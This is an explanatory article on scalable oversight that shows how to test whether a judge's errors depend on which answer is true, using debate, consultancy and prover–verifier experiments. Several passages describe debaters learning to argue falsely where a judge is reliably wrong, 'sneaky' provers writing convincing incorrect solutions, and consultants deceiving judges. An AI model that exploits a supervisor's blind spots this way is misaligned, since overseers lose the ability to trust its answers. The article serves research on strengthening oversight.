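# Measuring whether a judge's errors depend on which answer is true

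## What it means for a judge's errors to depend on the truth

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how people or weaker AI systems can supervise systems that know more or can do more than they can. In several of its methods, a stronger system argues for an answer or writes out a solution, and a less capable judge, either a person or a language model, decides whether to believe it. In experiments, the researchers already know the correct answer (the ground truth), and they usually report a single accuracy figure, the share of questions on which the judge's verdict matches the ground truth.

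Two judges can both be 80% accurate but make very different errors. One might be wrong a fifth of the time, more or less at random. Another might be nearly always right except on one type of question, where it mostly picks the false answer. Telling them apart requires checking whether the chance of an error depends on which answer is true.

### Debate, consultancy and the prover–verifier game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI agents to debate each other in front of a human, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. In their example, one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than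 to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to test whether this claim holds in a given setting, so it could hold for some questions but not others.

In consultancy, a single consultant argues for one answer, with no opponent, while the judge asks questions. For example, a consultant who has read a story might insist that its narrator left home out of fear, and the judge has to decide whether that is true. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave the consultant a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. They meant this as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which a model can learn to sound right to people who cannot tell whether it is right. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also studied "open" versions, in which the consultant or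 one of the debaters defends the answer that the model would give if asked directly.

In a prover–verifier game, the judge is called the verifier, and it accepts or rejects what a single prover submits. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) rewarded the prover when the verifier said "yes", whether or not that was correct, and rewarded the verifier for being right. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game to school mathematics word problems. The prover, a larger model, writes a worked solution, and the verifier, a smaller model, estimates whether the solution's answer is correct. A "helpful" prover aims to be convincing and correct, and a "sneaky" prover aims to be convincing and incorrect.

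### The hidden-story setting

Testing a judge requires questions with known answers that the judge cannot look up or work out alone. Many debate experiments take them from QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English texts that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Question writers read each text in full before writing questions about it, and other annotators, also with the full text and no time limit, confirmed that each question had one best answer. About half the questions form a "hard" subset, which most annotators got wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the text.

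Michael and colleagues took hard questions about old science-fiction stories and cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the wrong one that annotators had most often picked as the best distractor. The debaters read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short certified quotations, which could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and both models and people as judges, with a tool that marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) and *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also use QuALITY stories hidden from the judge.

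The debaters in this setting have information the judge lacks, but a future AI system may also reason better than its supervisor. Kenton and colleagues therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic and other fields where the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less capable.

Because the stories are fiction, judges start with almost no opinion about which answer is true. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. This isolates the effect of the arguments, but it also removes one likely cause of uneven errors, the judge's existing beliefs. A judge who errs evenly on stories they haven't read may therefore still err unevenly on questions about the real world.

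### Two conditional probabilities

Take a set of yes-or-no questions. A judge's error is truth-independent when

P(wrong verdict | "yes" is true) = P(wrong verdict | "no" is true),

where the bar reads "given that". It is truth-correlated when the two probabilities differ. Suppose "yes" is true for 100 questions and "no" for another 100. A judge who misses 20 of each has truth-independent errors. A judge who misses 5 of the first hundred and 35 of the second has the same 80% accuracy and strongly truth-correlated errors. In a prover–verifier game the two possible truths are "this solution is correct" and "this solution is flawed", and the two probabilities are the wrong-rejection rate and the wrong-acceptance rate. Debates allow the same split when one side proposes an answer, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) divides judge errors into endorsements of wrong answers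 and rejections of correct ones.

The comparison depends on how one sorts the questions, because "which answer is true" can mean the true answer's position on the page, the kind of answer it is, or the truth about one particular question.

A transcript presents two answers as A and B, and language models often favour one position. A judge might be right 90% of the time when the true answer is in position A and 70% of the time when it is in position B. Sorted by position, these errors are truth-correlated. But if a coin flip decides which answer goes where, every true answer lands in each position half the time, and the chance of a wrong verdict is ½ × 10% + ½ × 30% = 20% whether "yes" or "no" is true. The preference is still a problem, because a judge who always picked A would be right half the time and would give the debaters nothing to learn from, but it does not favour false answers. Kenton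 and colleagues concluded that random placement is enough and that judging every debate in both orders is unnecessary.

All of this depends on the coin flip. In their single-order runs, Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first, as Kenton and colleagues learned from them. With that order, the imaginary judge would score 90% and a judge with the opposite leaning would score 70%, for reasons unrelated to the arguments. Khan and colleagues guarded against this in their main procedure by collecting two verdicts on each debate, one in each order.

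Some judges favour a certain kind of answer. They lean towards "yes", accept any solution that looks tidy, or prefer the intuitive answer to the surprising one. Shuffling the slots doesn't remove this preference, because the content moves with the answer. Irving and colleagues worried from the start that if one debater opens with a falsehood the human already believes, no argument from the other side might change the human's mind. Psychologists call this tendency belief bias, the habit of rating arguments by whether their conclusions fit prior beliefs. Measured accuracy then depends heavily on the mix of questions. A judge who is right 95% of the time when the intuitive answer is true, and 20% of the time when the surprising one is, scores 80% on a test with four intuitive truths for every surprising one. On an even mix, the same judge scores 57.5%.

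A judge can also fail on the same question every time, through fresh debates and in both orders, perhaps because a passage in the story is misleading or because the judge lacks a concept the answer needs. Sorting questions by kind can hide such failures completely. In the example of 200 yes-or-no questions, suppose the judge always misses the same 20 of the 100 questions whose true answer is yes, and the same 20 of the 100 whose true answer is no. The error rate is 20% in both groups, so the errors are truth-independent by the yes-or-no comparison, even though the false side wins every debate on those 40 questions. Detecting this requires repeated judgments of the same question, because a single wrong verdict could come from either bad luck or a fixed mistake.

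Research on automatic checkers uses a related but slightly different distinction, between random and systematic errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) examines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model is rewarded for each output that a checker accepts. It calls an error random if the chance of making it depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if that chance also depends on the question or the output itself. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, adopts the same distinction. Under this definition, a checker that accepts every correct solution and a random fifth of flawed ones makes random errors, but those errors are also truth-correlated, because its wrong-acceptance rate is 20% and its wrong-rejection rate is zero. The judge with forty hopeless questions makes systematic errors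 that the yes-or-no comparison does not detect. Whether the two error rates are equal therefore does not establish whether a judge is harmful.

### Why training raises the stakes

When developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, each verdict rewards one side. An even judge could be right 80% of the time on every question, while a lopsided judge could be right 95% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Both would be right on 80% of verdicts overall, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80.

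Averaged over all questions, the honest side wins 80% of debates with either judge. With the lopsided judge, however, it wins 95% on the first four-fifths of questions and only 20% on the last fifth. In the design of Irving and colleagues, debaters choose which answer to defend, so a debater can exploit this. If it learns to recognise the last fifth and argues falsely only there, its win rate against an honest opponent rises from 80% to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 92%. No such policy exists for the even judge, because the honest side is more likely to win on every question.

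Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed this contrast mathematically for models that learn from a noisy checker. In their analysis, the direction of learning depends only on the probability that the checker accepts a correct solution minus the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. If this difference is positive, incorrect solutions die out and noise only slows the process. If it is zero, the model drifts. If it is negative, incorrect solutions multiply until they take over. If we treat a win in debate as an acceptance and calculate the difference for each question, the even judge has a difference of +0.6 on every question, while the lopsided judge has +0.9 on four fifths of the questions and −0.6 on the rest. Applying the result to debate is only an analogy. A real model also carries habits from one question to another, so honesty learned on the easy four fifths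 might spread to the remaining fifth, or dishonesty learned on that fifth might spread to the others.

The same reasoning appears in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), an outline of the argument a developer would need in order to show that a debate-trained system is safe to deploy. The sketch says that random errors by human judges "should wash out" over training, leaving only systematic error to worry about. This slightly understates the harm from random error. Gupta and Joshi found that it mostly slows learning but also lowers final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or when a penalty holds the model close to its starting point. The evidence supports the sketch's concern about systematic error. Egashira and colleagues found that whether training stalled or collapsed depended on the pattern of a checker's mistakes, not their overall rate.

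Training also changes which mistakes a judge sees. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what developers observe during such training, including the reward, is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, and that correcting them takes extra information about correctness from audits.

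In debate theory, the problem appears as a gap between guarantees that hold on average and guarantees that hold for each question. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out that an earlier protocol guarantees honest debaters on all but a small fraction of questions. That fraction could consist of the same questions every time. Their own protocol makes honesty the best strategy on each question, for problems that break down into sub-questions in a sufficiently stable way. It still relies on a human to answer the last sub-question, and a human who is reliably wrong there would lead it to a wrong answer.

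### Random noise and systematic error in the human judge

Hilton and Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, consider that remaining weakness. They describe an ideal procedure that explores a whole tree of arguments and consults a human at the end of each branch. This would take far too long to run, so debate serves as a shortcut to the procedure's result. Their model treats the human as a function from questions to probability distributions over answers, so the same person may answer the same question differently on different occasions.

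The procedure has to handle two sorts of human error. It can overcome random noise by sampling enough answers. More samples do not correct systematic error, so the procedure must instead reach the conclusion through different questions that the human does not get wrong. For example, if a person answers a question correctly 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, the majority of eleven answers is right about 99% of the time, but if the person is right 20% of the time, the majority is right about 1% of the time.

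Hilton and Irving then assume that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. In their remedy, Alice defends a claim in a debate and Bob attacks it, and Bob may overwrite the human's answers on up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would hold up whichever answers were wrong, up to that fraction.

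A judge's error rate depends on which questions are counted. These could be the questions people ordinarily meet or the ones trained debaters end up putting to the judge, and the two sets may have little in common. Debaters might steer towards strange questions that are rare among ordinary ones and that the judge usually gets wrong. A judge with a 1% error rate on everyday questions could then be wrong in most of the debates that matter.

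## Designing the test and computing the two error rates

An error rate describes a judge only on the questions in the test, so the first step is to choose the questions. Experimenters must already know the answers, which limits the test to fields where someone can establish the truth, such as mathematics or programming. This excludes the fields where nobody can establish the truth, even though oversight matters most there.

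Suppose experimenters give a verifier 200 worked solutions, each to a different mathematics problem. It accepts 92 of the 100 correct solutions and 38 of the 100 incorrect ones.

### Setting up the test

Before collecting any verdicts, the experimenters write down which property of the answer they will use to split them. For the verifier, it is whether the solution is correct. In a debate on yes-or-no questions, it might be whether the truth is "yes", or whether the true answer is the one most people would guess. They choose the property early because any set of verdicts can be split in many ways. If a judge's errors are perfectly even and an analyst tries 20 unrelated splits, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is 64%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, corrects for this by adjusting for every comparison it runs, including those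 an analyst might prefer not to report. The drawback of choosing early is that confirming an unexpected pattern requires a new set of questions.

Next, the experimenters make each answer true about equally often. With 180 correct solutions and only 20 incorrect ones, the verifier's wrong-acceptance rate would be estimated from just 20 verdicts, and the uncertainty about the gap between its error rates would roughly double. Balance is hard to achieve because, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Balanced Accuracy*, people building a test set do not yet know the true labels, and the rarer kind of item can be costly to find. Discarding surplus items wastes paid-for labels, while duplicating scarce ones distorts the sample.

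Planting errors in correct solutions solves the supply problem, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), AI overseers checked restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Each flawed recommendation broke exactly one requirement, and the review that revealed the problem was always on screen. The overseers caught more than 99% of the flaws. Chen and colleagues caution that this result does not show how overseers would handle concealed errors, which a prover trained to deceive would produce.

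The two sides should also match in other respects. If most of the incorrect solutions were in geometry and most of the correct ones in algebra, a gap in error rates might only show that the verifier is bad at geometry. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell when using a tool is a good idea. For each situation, the answer was "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the other half, so the description of the situation gave no hint of the answer.

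If the judge sees two answers side by side, a coin flip decides which goes first. Judging each debate in both orders is a stricter check, but it doubles the number of judgements. The wording of the question can also favour one side. Dong and colleagues also asked their questions in reversed form, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "no" meant using the tool. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, an apparent bias against acting was mostly a bias towards the word "no". The other twelve were still biased against acting after the researchers allowed for this. The experimenters testing the verifier could likewise ask "Is this solution flawed?" on half the questions.

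For every judgment, the experimenters record the verdict, the judge's confidence, the order of the answers and which judge gave the verdict. A verifier might accept both a correct and an incorrect solution because it can't tell them apart, or because it can but is lenient. The verdicts are the same in both cases, but in the second the verifier should be more confident in the correct solution.

Asking for more information can change the judge's verdicts, however. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five language models whether programs met their requirements. The models rejected more correct code when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected program. Instructions can also affect human judges. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, describes research on lie detection in which suspicion makes people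 worse at recognising truths and better at recognising lies, with the gains and losses averaging out. A warning that the consultant may be lying could therefore change both error rates without changing overall accuracy. The instructions and the form of the reply need to be the same on both sides of the split.

Levine also points out that some liars look honest to almost everyone and some honest people look shifty, so a study with few speakers can come out either way by chance. The same risk exists when all the arguments in a test come from one debater model. Using several debater models makes the result more general but leaves fewer judgments per model.

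### One question has only one true answer

Experimenters can rerun a question with new debaters, in a different order, or with the consultant on the other side, but they cannot change which answer is true. If the verifier wrongly accepts a solution, nobody can observe what it would have done had that same solution been correct. Experimenters therefore have to estimate how errors depend on the truth by comparing two groups of questions that differ in which answer is true. The comparison is less reliable the more the groups differ in other ways.

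Matched pairs make the groups as similar as possible. Each pair contains an item and a copy with a small edit that reverses the right answer. For example, a correct solution might multiply 12 boxes by 6 eggs per box to get 72, and its partner might add them to get 18. For a reading question, the edit might change one event in the story so that "yes" becomes "no". *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) introduced sets of such edits, called contrast sets. They are nearly the opposite of adversarial examples, which are inputs edited to change a model's answer without changing the right answer.

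Jin and Chen paired a correct program with a buggy one written for the same requirement, across more than 700 programming tasks. Dong and colleagues crossed two tools with two situations. A humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, while an industrial dehumidifier does the reverse. All four questions require the same two facts, what the tool does and what the room needs, so a model cannot do well just by favoring humidifiers.

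If the judge sees the two members of a pair separately, it can be right about both, accept both, reject both, or get them exactly backwards. Suppose the 200 solutions had been 100 matched pairs and the verifier never got a pair backwards. It would then have been right about both members of 54 pairs, accepted both in 38 and rejected both in 8. The 38 pairs would show directly that the verifier often accepts a solution whether or not it is correct.

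Writing the pairs takes skill, and a clumsy edit can reveal the correct answer. Small edits also produce small flaws, so they provide little evidence about solutions whose whole approach is mistaken. In a debate, the debaters have to argue again about the edited version, because their old arguments may no longer apply.

### From counts to error rates

| | Accepted | Rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
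| 100 correct solutions | 92 | 8 | wrong rejection: 8% |
| 100 incorrect solutions | 38 | 62 | wrong acceptance: 38% |

The verifier gives 92 + 62 = 154 correct verdicts out of 200, which is an accuracy of 77%. Its two error rates are

wrong-rejection rate = correct solutions rejected ÷ all correct solutions = 8 ÷ 100 = 8%,

wrong-acceptance rate = incorrect solutions accepted ÷ all incorrect solutions = 38 ÷ 100 = 38%.

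*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the complements of these rates, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the probability that the judge accepts a correct solution, here 0.92. Specificity is the probability that the judge rejects an incorrect one, here 0.62.

The wrong-rejection rate is the fraction of correct solutions that the judge rejects, and the wrong-acceptance rate is the fraction of incorrect solutions that it accepts. The share of all errors that are wrong acceptances also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect solutions. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, reports this share as about 60–65% for its three best judges. In the example, 38 of the verifier's 46 errors, or 83%, are wrong acceptances. With 900 correct solutions and 100 incorrect ones, the same error rates would produce 72 wrong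 rejections and 38 wrong acceptances, so wrong acceptances would be only 35% of the errors.

The gap between the two error rates is 38 − 8 = 30 percentage points. To find out how much of it could be chance, the experimenters compute a standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if they repeated the test with new questions:

√(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 100 + 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.056.

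A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 19 to 41 points. Zero is far outside this interval, so the verifier's errors depend on which answer is true.

This formula assumes that sampling error follows a bell curve, which is risky for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, 95% intervals computed this way for a single accuracy figure contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The method also fails when a judge makes no errors. After 20 correct verdicts out of 20, it gives a standard error of zero, so the interval excludes any error rate above zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which in this case still allows an error rate of up to about 16%. The choice hardly matters for the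 verifier, since combining the Wilson intervals for its two error rates again gives an interval of roughly 19 to 41 points for the gap.

In the matched-pair version, if the judge never got both members of a pair wrong, the interval would run from about 18 to 42 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing when comparing two models, because both tend to struggle with the same questions and pairing removes that shared difficulty. But when a leaning judge wrongly accepts the flawed member of a pair, it usually gets the correct member right, so pairing makes the comparison fairer but the interval slightly wider than it would be without pairing.

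### Accuracy changes with the mix of questions

Accuracy is an average of the two success rates, weighted by how common each kind of solution is. If 90% of solutions are correct, the verifier's accuracy is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 62% = 89%. If only 10% are correct, it is 0.1 × 92% + 0.9 × 62% = 65%. At the 90% mix, a verifier that accepted every solution would have a higher accuracy, 90%.

Balanced accuracy avoids the problem by weighting the two kinds equally: (92% + 62%) ÷ 2 = 77%, whatever the mix. Youden's J carries the same information on another scale:

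J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.92 + 0.62 − 1 = 0.54.

J also equals the acceptance rate for correct solutions minus the acceptance rate for incorrect ones, which here is 0.92 − 0.38 = 0.54. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, this difference sets the direction of learning. A judge that guesses at random has a J of 0 and a perfect judge has a J of 1. Collot and colleagues show that J determines how well a judge can compare two models. If one model solves 10 percentage points more problems than another, the example verifier's acceptance rates for the two will differ by only 5.4 points on average.

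They give a case in which the choice of measure changes which judge scores higher. In a set where 8.3% of the responses broke a rule, the first judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other responses. The second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher ordinary accuracy, 90% to 85%, but the first had higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%.

Macro-F1, another common alternative, is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of that kind of solution the judge labels correctly and the share of the judge's labels for that kind that are right. Among the 200 solutions, F1 is 2 × 92 ÷ (2 × 92 + 38 + 8) = 0.80 for correct solutions and 2 × 62 ÷ (2 × 62 + 8 + 38) = 0.73 for incorrect ones, so macro-F1 is 0.76.

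| Share of solutions that are correct | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 77% | 0.73 |
| 50% | 77% | 77% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.55 |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports macro-F1 because judges that default to one verdict could score well on accuracy, and consultancy in particular makes judges agree with whoever proposed the answer. As the table shows, macro-F1 also changes with the mix of correct and incorrect proposed answers. This matters little when comparing debate with consultancy on the same proposed answers, as that study does, but it makes scores from different sets of answers hard to compare.

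The two separate error rates show which way a judge leans, but balanced accuracy and J do not. A judge that is right on 77% of correct solutions and 77% of incorrect ones has the same J as the example verifier, 0.54, but no gap between its error rates. In Dong and colleagues' test of when a model should call a tool, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

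### Telling ability from leaning

A judge with a high wrong-acceptance rate may be unable to recognise flawed solutions, or it may recognise them fairly well but accept them when in doubt. The first problem requires a more capable judge, and the second requires a stricter threshold. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, distinguishes the two problems.

The theory assumes that each solution produces some impression of correctness in the judge, and that the judge accepts when the impression exceeds a threshold. Impressions of correct and incorrect solutions form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. (This is a different quantity from the sensitivity of 0.92 above.) The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. The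 formulas use a function z, which turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve:

d′ = z(0.92) − z(0.38) = 1.405 − (−0.305) ≈ 1.71,

c = −½ × [z(0.92) + z(0.38)] = −½ × (1.405 − 0.305) ≈ −0.55.

Because the calculation treats acceptance as the positive response, a negative c means the verifier is biased towards accepting. If it kept the same d′ and moved its threshold to the midpoint, it would judge about 80% of each kind of solution correctly. Its leniency therefore lowers accuracy on an even mix by about three points, and nearly all of the 30-point gap comes from where it sets its threshold.

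Chen and colleagues used these measures to explain a drop in accuracy among overseers who were given the same recommendations with increasingly detailed accounts of how an assistant had supposedly checked them. Average accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, but d′, which measures the ability to tell sound recommendations from flawed ones, did not fall (it was 2.42 with no account and 2.68 with the most detailed one). Meanwhile, c moved from −0.94 to −1.58. Their calculation treats rejection as the positive response, so this shift means the overseers became more inclined to reject. Wrong rejections rose from 39% to 60%. Because the overseers caught almost every flaw, d′ depends on a handful of misses and is imprecise, but the rise in wrong rejections is clear from the raw rates.

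A judge that strongly favours one answer can also score about the same as one that guesses at random. MSUToday (2025), Michigan State University's news site, reported on research in which an AI system judged whether people were lying. In one of the studies, it correctly identified 85.8% of lies and 19.5% of truths. On an even mix of lies and truths, its accuracy would be about 53%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, even though it called most statements lies. Its d′ is only about 0.2, so it could barely tell lies from truths, and its criterion lay almost a full standard deviation towards "lie".

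When a judge accepts all or none of one kind of solution, z is infinite. Chen and colleagues apply a standard correction that adds half a verdict to each count and one to each total, so 100 acceptances out of 100 become 100.5 out of 101. A more serious problem is that the simple formulas assume both bell curves have the same width, which can't be checked from two error rates alone. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) argues for fitting a model that lets the widths differ, which requires confidence ratings as well as verdicts. In that study, changing the randomness of a language model's output shifted both its sensitivity and its criterion.

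### Does the judge reward telling the truth?

Accuracy is harder to interpret in consultancy because it depends on how often the consultant argues for the true answer. Suppose a judge gives an honest consultant's answer a probability of 0.8 and a dishonest consultant's answer a probability of 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for the true answer. If a coin flip decides which answer the consultant defends, the judge gives the truth an average probability of ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.60. If the consultant defends the truth 90% of the time, the average rises to 0.76, although the judge is just as easy to fool as before.

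In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) therefore object to comparing debate with consultancy by judge accuracy. They argue that when consultants defend a random answer, the usual result shows only that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear one side that is wrong half the time. If consultants instead choose which answer to defend, the result depends on how honest current models happen to be. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so a judge that believed whatever it heard would be highly accurate while providing no oversight.

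Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares the reward for arguing truthfully with the reward for arguing falsely:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing an agent argue for it, and p(false) is the probability that it gives the false answer after hearing an agent argue for that. The two need not add up to one, because they come from separate conversations. In the example above, log p(true) − log p(false) is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29, however often the consultant tells the truth. For the judge that believes everything, it is log 1 − log 1 = 0.

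Logarithms become infinite when a judge gives an answer zero probability, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues report a version based on squared errors (Brier scores), which simplifies to 2 × [p(true) − p(false)]. If the judge only accepts or rejects, this is twice Youden's J, and the example verifier would score 1.08. In a small demonstration with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, depending on its format, and consultancy scored 0.28 to 0.37. The judge working alone scored 1.24, so talking to a consultant made it much easier to mislead.

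When two identical debaters argue simultaneously for opposite answers, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater counts as the agent, so the agent score difference only measures how well the judge does on average. Like accuracy, it can hide a group of questions on which a debater scores better by lying. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst scores as well as the average. Experimenters can also compute the score separately for each kind of true answer.

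### How many questions are enough?

The example verifier's gap is so large that 27 solutions of each kind would usually reveal it. Smaller gaps need far more. A standard calculation asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level:

n per side = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

Telling a 15% error rate from a 25% one takes 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 247, or about 250, items per side. With only 100 per side, the experimenters would miss that difference more often than they found it. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items needed, so telling 17.5% from 22.5% takes about 1,000 per side. *evalci* includes a calculator for this, with a simulation for questions that are not independent.

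For a fixed number of solutions, an equal split between correct and incorrect ones is usually close to the best choice. In the example, the best split of 200 solutions is about 72 correct and 128 incorrect, which narrows the interval for the gap only from ±10.9 points to ±10.5. Lee and colleagues, who want to correct a model's overall score for the judge's mistakes, propose labelling about ten items of each kind first and then collecting more of whichever kind adds most to the uncertainty.

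A study that finds no significant gap should state how large a gap it could have missed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* does this for two pairs of models for which debate had no detectable effect. The tests could reliably detect changes in macro-F1 of about 3 to 5 points, so the paper takes these results to rule out larger benefits but not smaller ones.

### Repeated questions and wrong labels

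Judging the same question several times adds less information than judging new ones. Suppose the verifier's 200 verdicts had come from only 40 solutions, 20 of each kind, judged five times each. If the five verdicts on a solution almost always agreed, the experimenters would have about 20 independent observations of each kind instead of 100, and the interval for the gap would widen to roughly 6 to 54 points. Treating all 200 verdicts as independent would give an interval of 19 to 41 points, which is too narrow.

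Different questions about the same text cause a similar problem, and many debate experiments take several questions from each story. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), another recent paper found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations were 40–60% too small. The usual remedy is to estimate uncertainty by resampling whole questions, or whole stories, together with all their verdicts. Chen and colleagues grouped their 4,551 judgments in this way because the judgments came from only 19 tasks. Repeats are still useful because they show which questions the judge always gets wrong.

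Wrong labels can create a gap or hide one. Suppose 10 of the 100 solutions marked incorrect are actually correct, perhaps because the answer key omitted an equivalent form of the answer. If the verifier accepts 92% of those, as it does other correct solutions, about 9 of its 38 apparent wrong acceptances were correct. Its true wrong-acceptance rate is then about 32%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. If instead 5% of the labels in each group were wrong, the true error rates would be 5% on correct solutions and 35% on incorrect ones, and the gap would still be 30 points. Label errors therefore distort this comparison most when they are concentrated in one group.

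Such errors are common enough to matter. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), a few programs that judges seemed to reject wrongly did contain bugs that the tests had missed. Matched pairs can contain such errors too, because the edit may not reverse the answer as intended. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines pairs of sentences in which one is supposed to be grammatical and the other not. For 19 of 348 English pairs, native speakers did not support the intended label. A panel of language models found only 11% of these bad pairs, while a single human judge found 47%.

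Rechecking the labels by hand is therefore worthwhile. Experimenters naturally recheck the cases where the judge disagreed with the label, but correcting only those removes the label errors that counted against the judge and leaves the ones that counted in its favour, which makes the judge look better than it is. A fair check also includes a random sample of the cases where the judge and the label agreed, drawn from both sides of the split.

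## What split accuracy showed in debates and consultancies

Consultancy verdicts split naturally into two groups, because every consultant defends either the true answer or the false one. Believing a consultant who defends the false answer is a wrong acceptance, and disbelieving one who defends the true answer is a wrong rejection.

### Honest and dishonest consultants

Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions with human judges between February and August 2023: 154 debates between people, 96 consultancies with a human consultant, 87 debates between copies of OpenAI's GPT-4, and 76 consultancies with GPT-4 as the consultant. Nineteen people served as both judges and debaters, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. A debater could write up to 750 characters a round, including 250 characters of quotations. A consultant could write twice as much, so the judge had the same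 amount to read per round in both formats. The judge asked questions, decided when to stop and gave a probability for each answer. A scoring rule rewarded judges for reporting their true beliefs and deducted a little for each extra round.

Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. By these averages, GPT-4 consultants were only slightly easier to supervise than human ones, but splitting accuracy by whether the consultant was honest shows a large difference between the two.

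| Consultant | Accuracy when honest | Accuracy when dishonest | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 88% | 60% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% | 80% |

Human consultants who defended the false answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. The 88% in the table follows from the other two figures if half the human consultants were honest. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were more accurate if it was dishonest. Judges sided with human consultants in about 64% of sessions and with GPT-4 in about 44%, although both kinds of consultant had an even chance of being honest.

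Michael and colleagues attribute the reversal to GPT-4's lack of skill at lying. A judge who caught it in a clumsy lie, or got it to give good arguments for the other answer, had a strong sign that it was arguing for the wrong one. An honest GPT-4 consultant gave no such sign, so the judge could never rule out an undiscovered lie. GPT-4 also made a weak case for true answers. It used only about a third of the space it had for new quotations, while human consultants used four fifths. The researchers add that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it a worse liar.

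The human consultants, by contrast, got practice. In feedback sessions, participants noted that a dishonest consultant asked for evidence for the other side could reply that the text contained none. Judges learned to ask for more of particular passages, since explaining them could force a dishonest consultant to contradict themselves.

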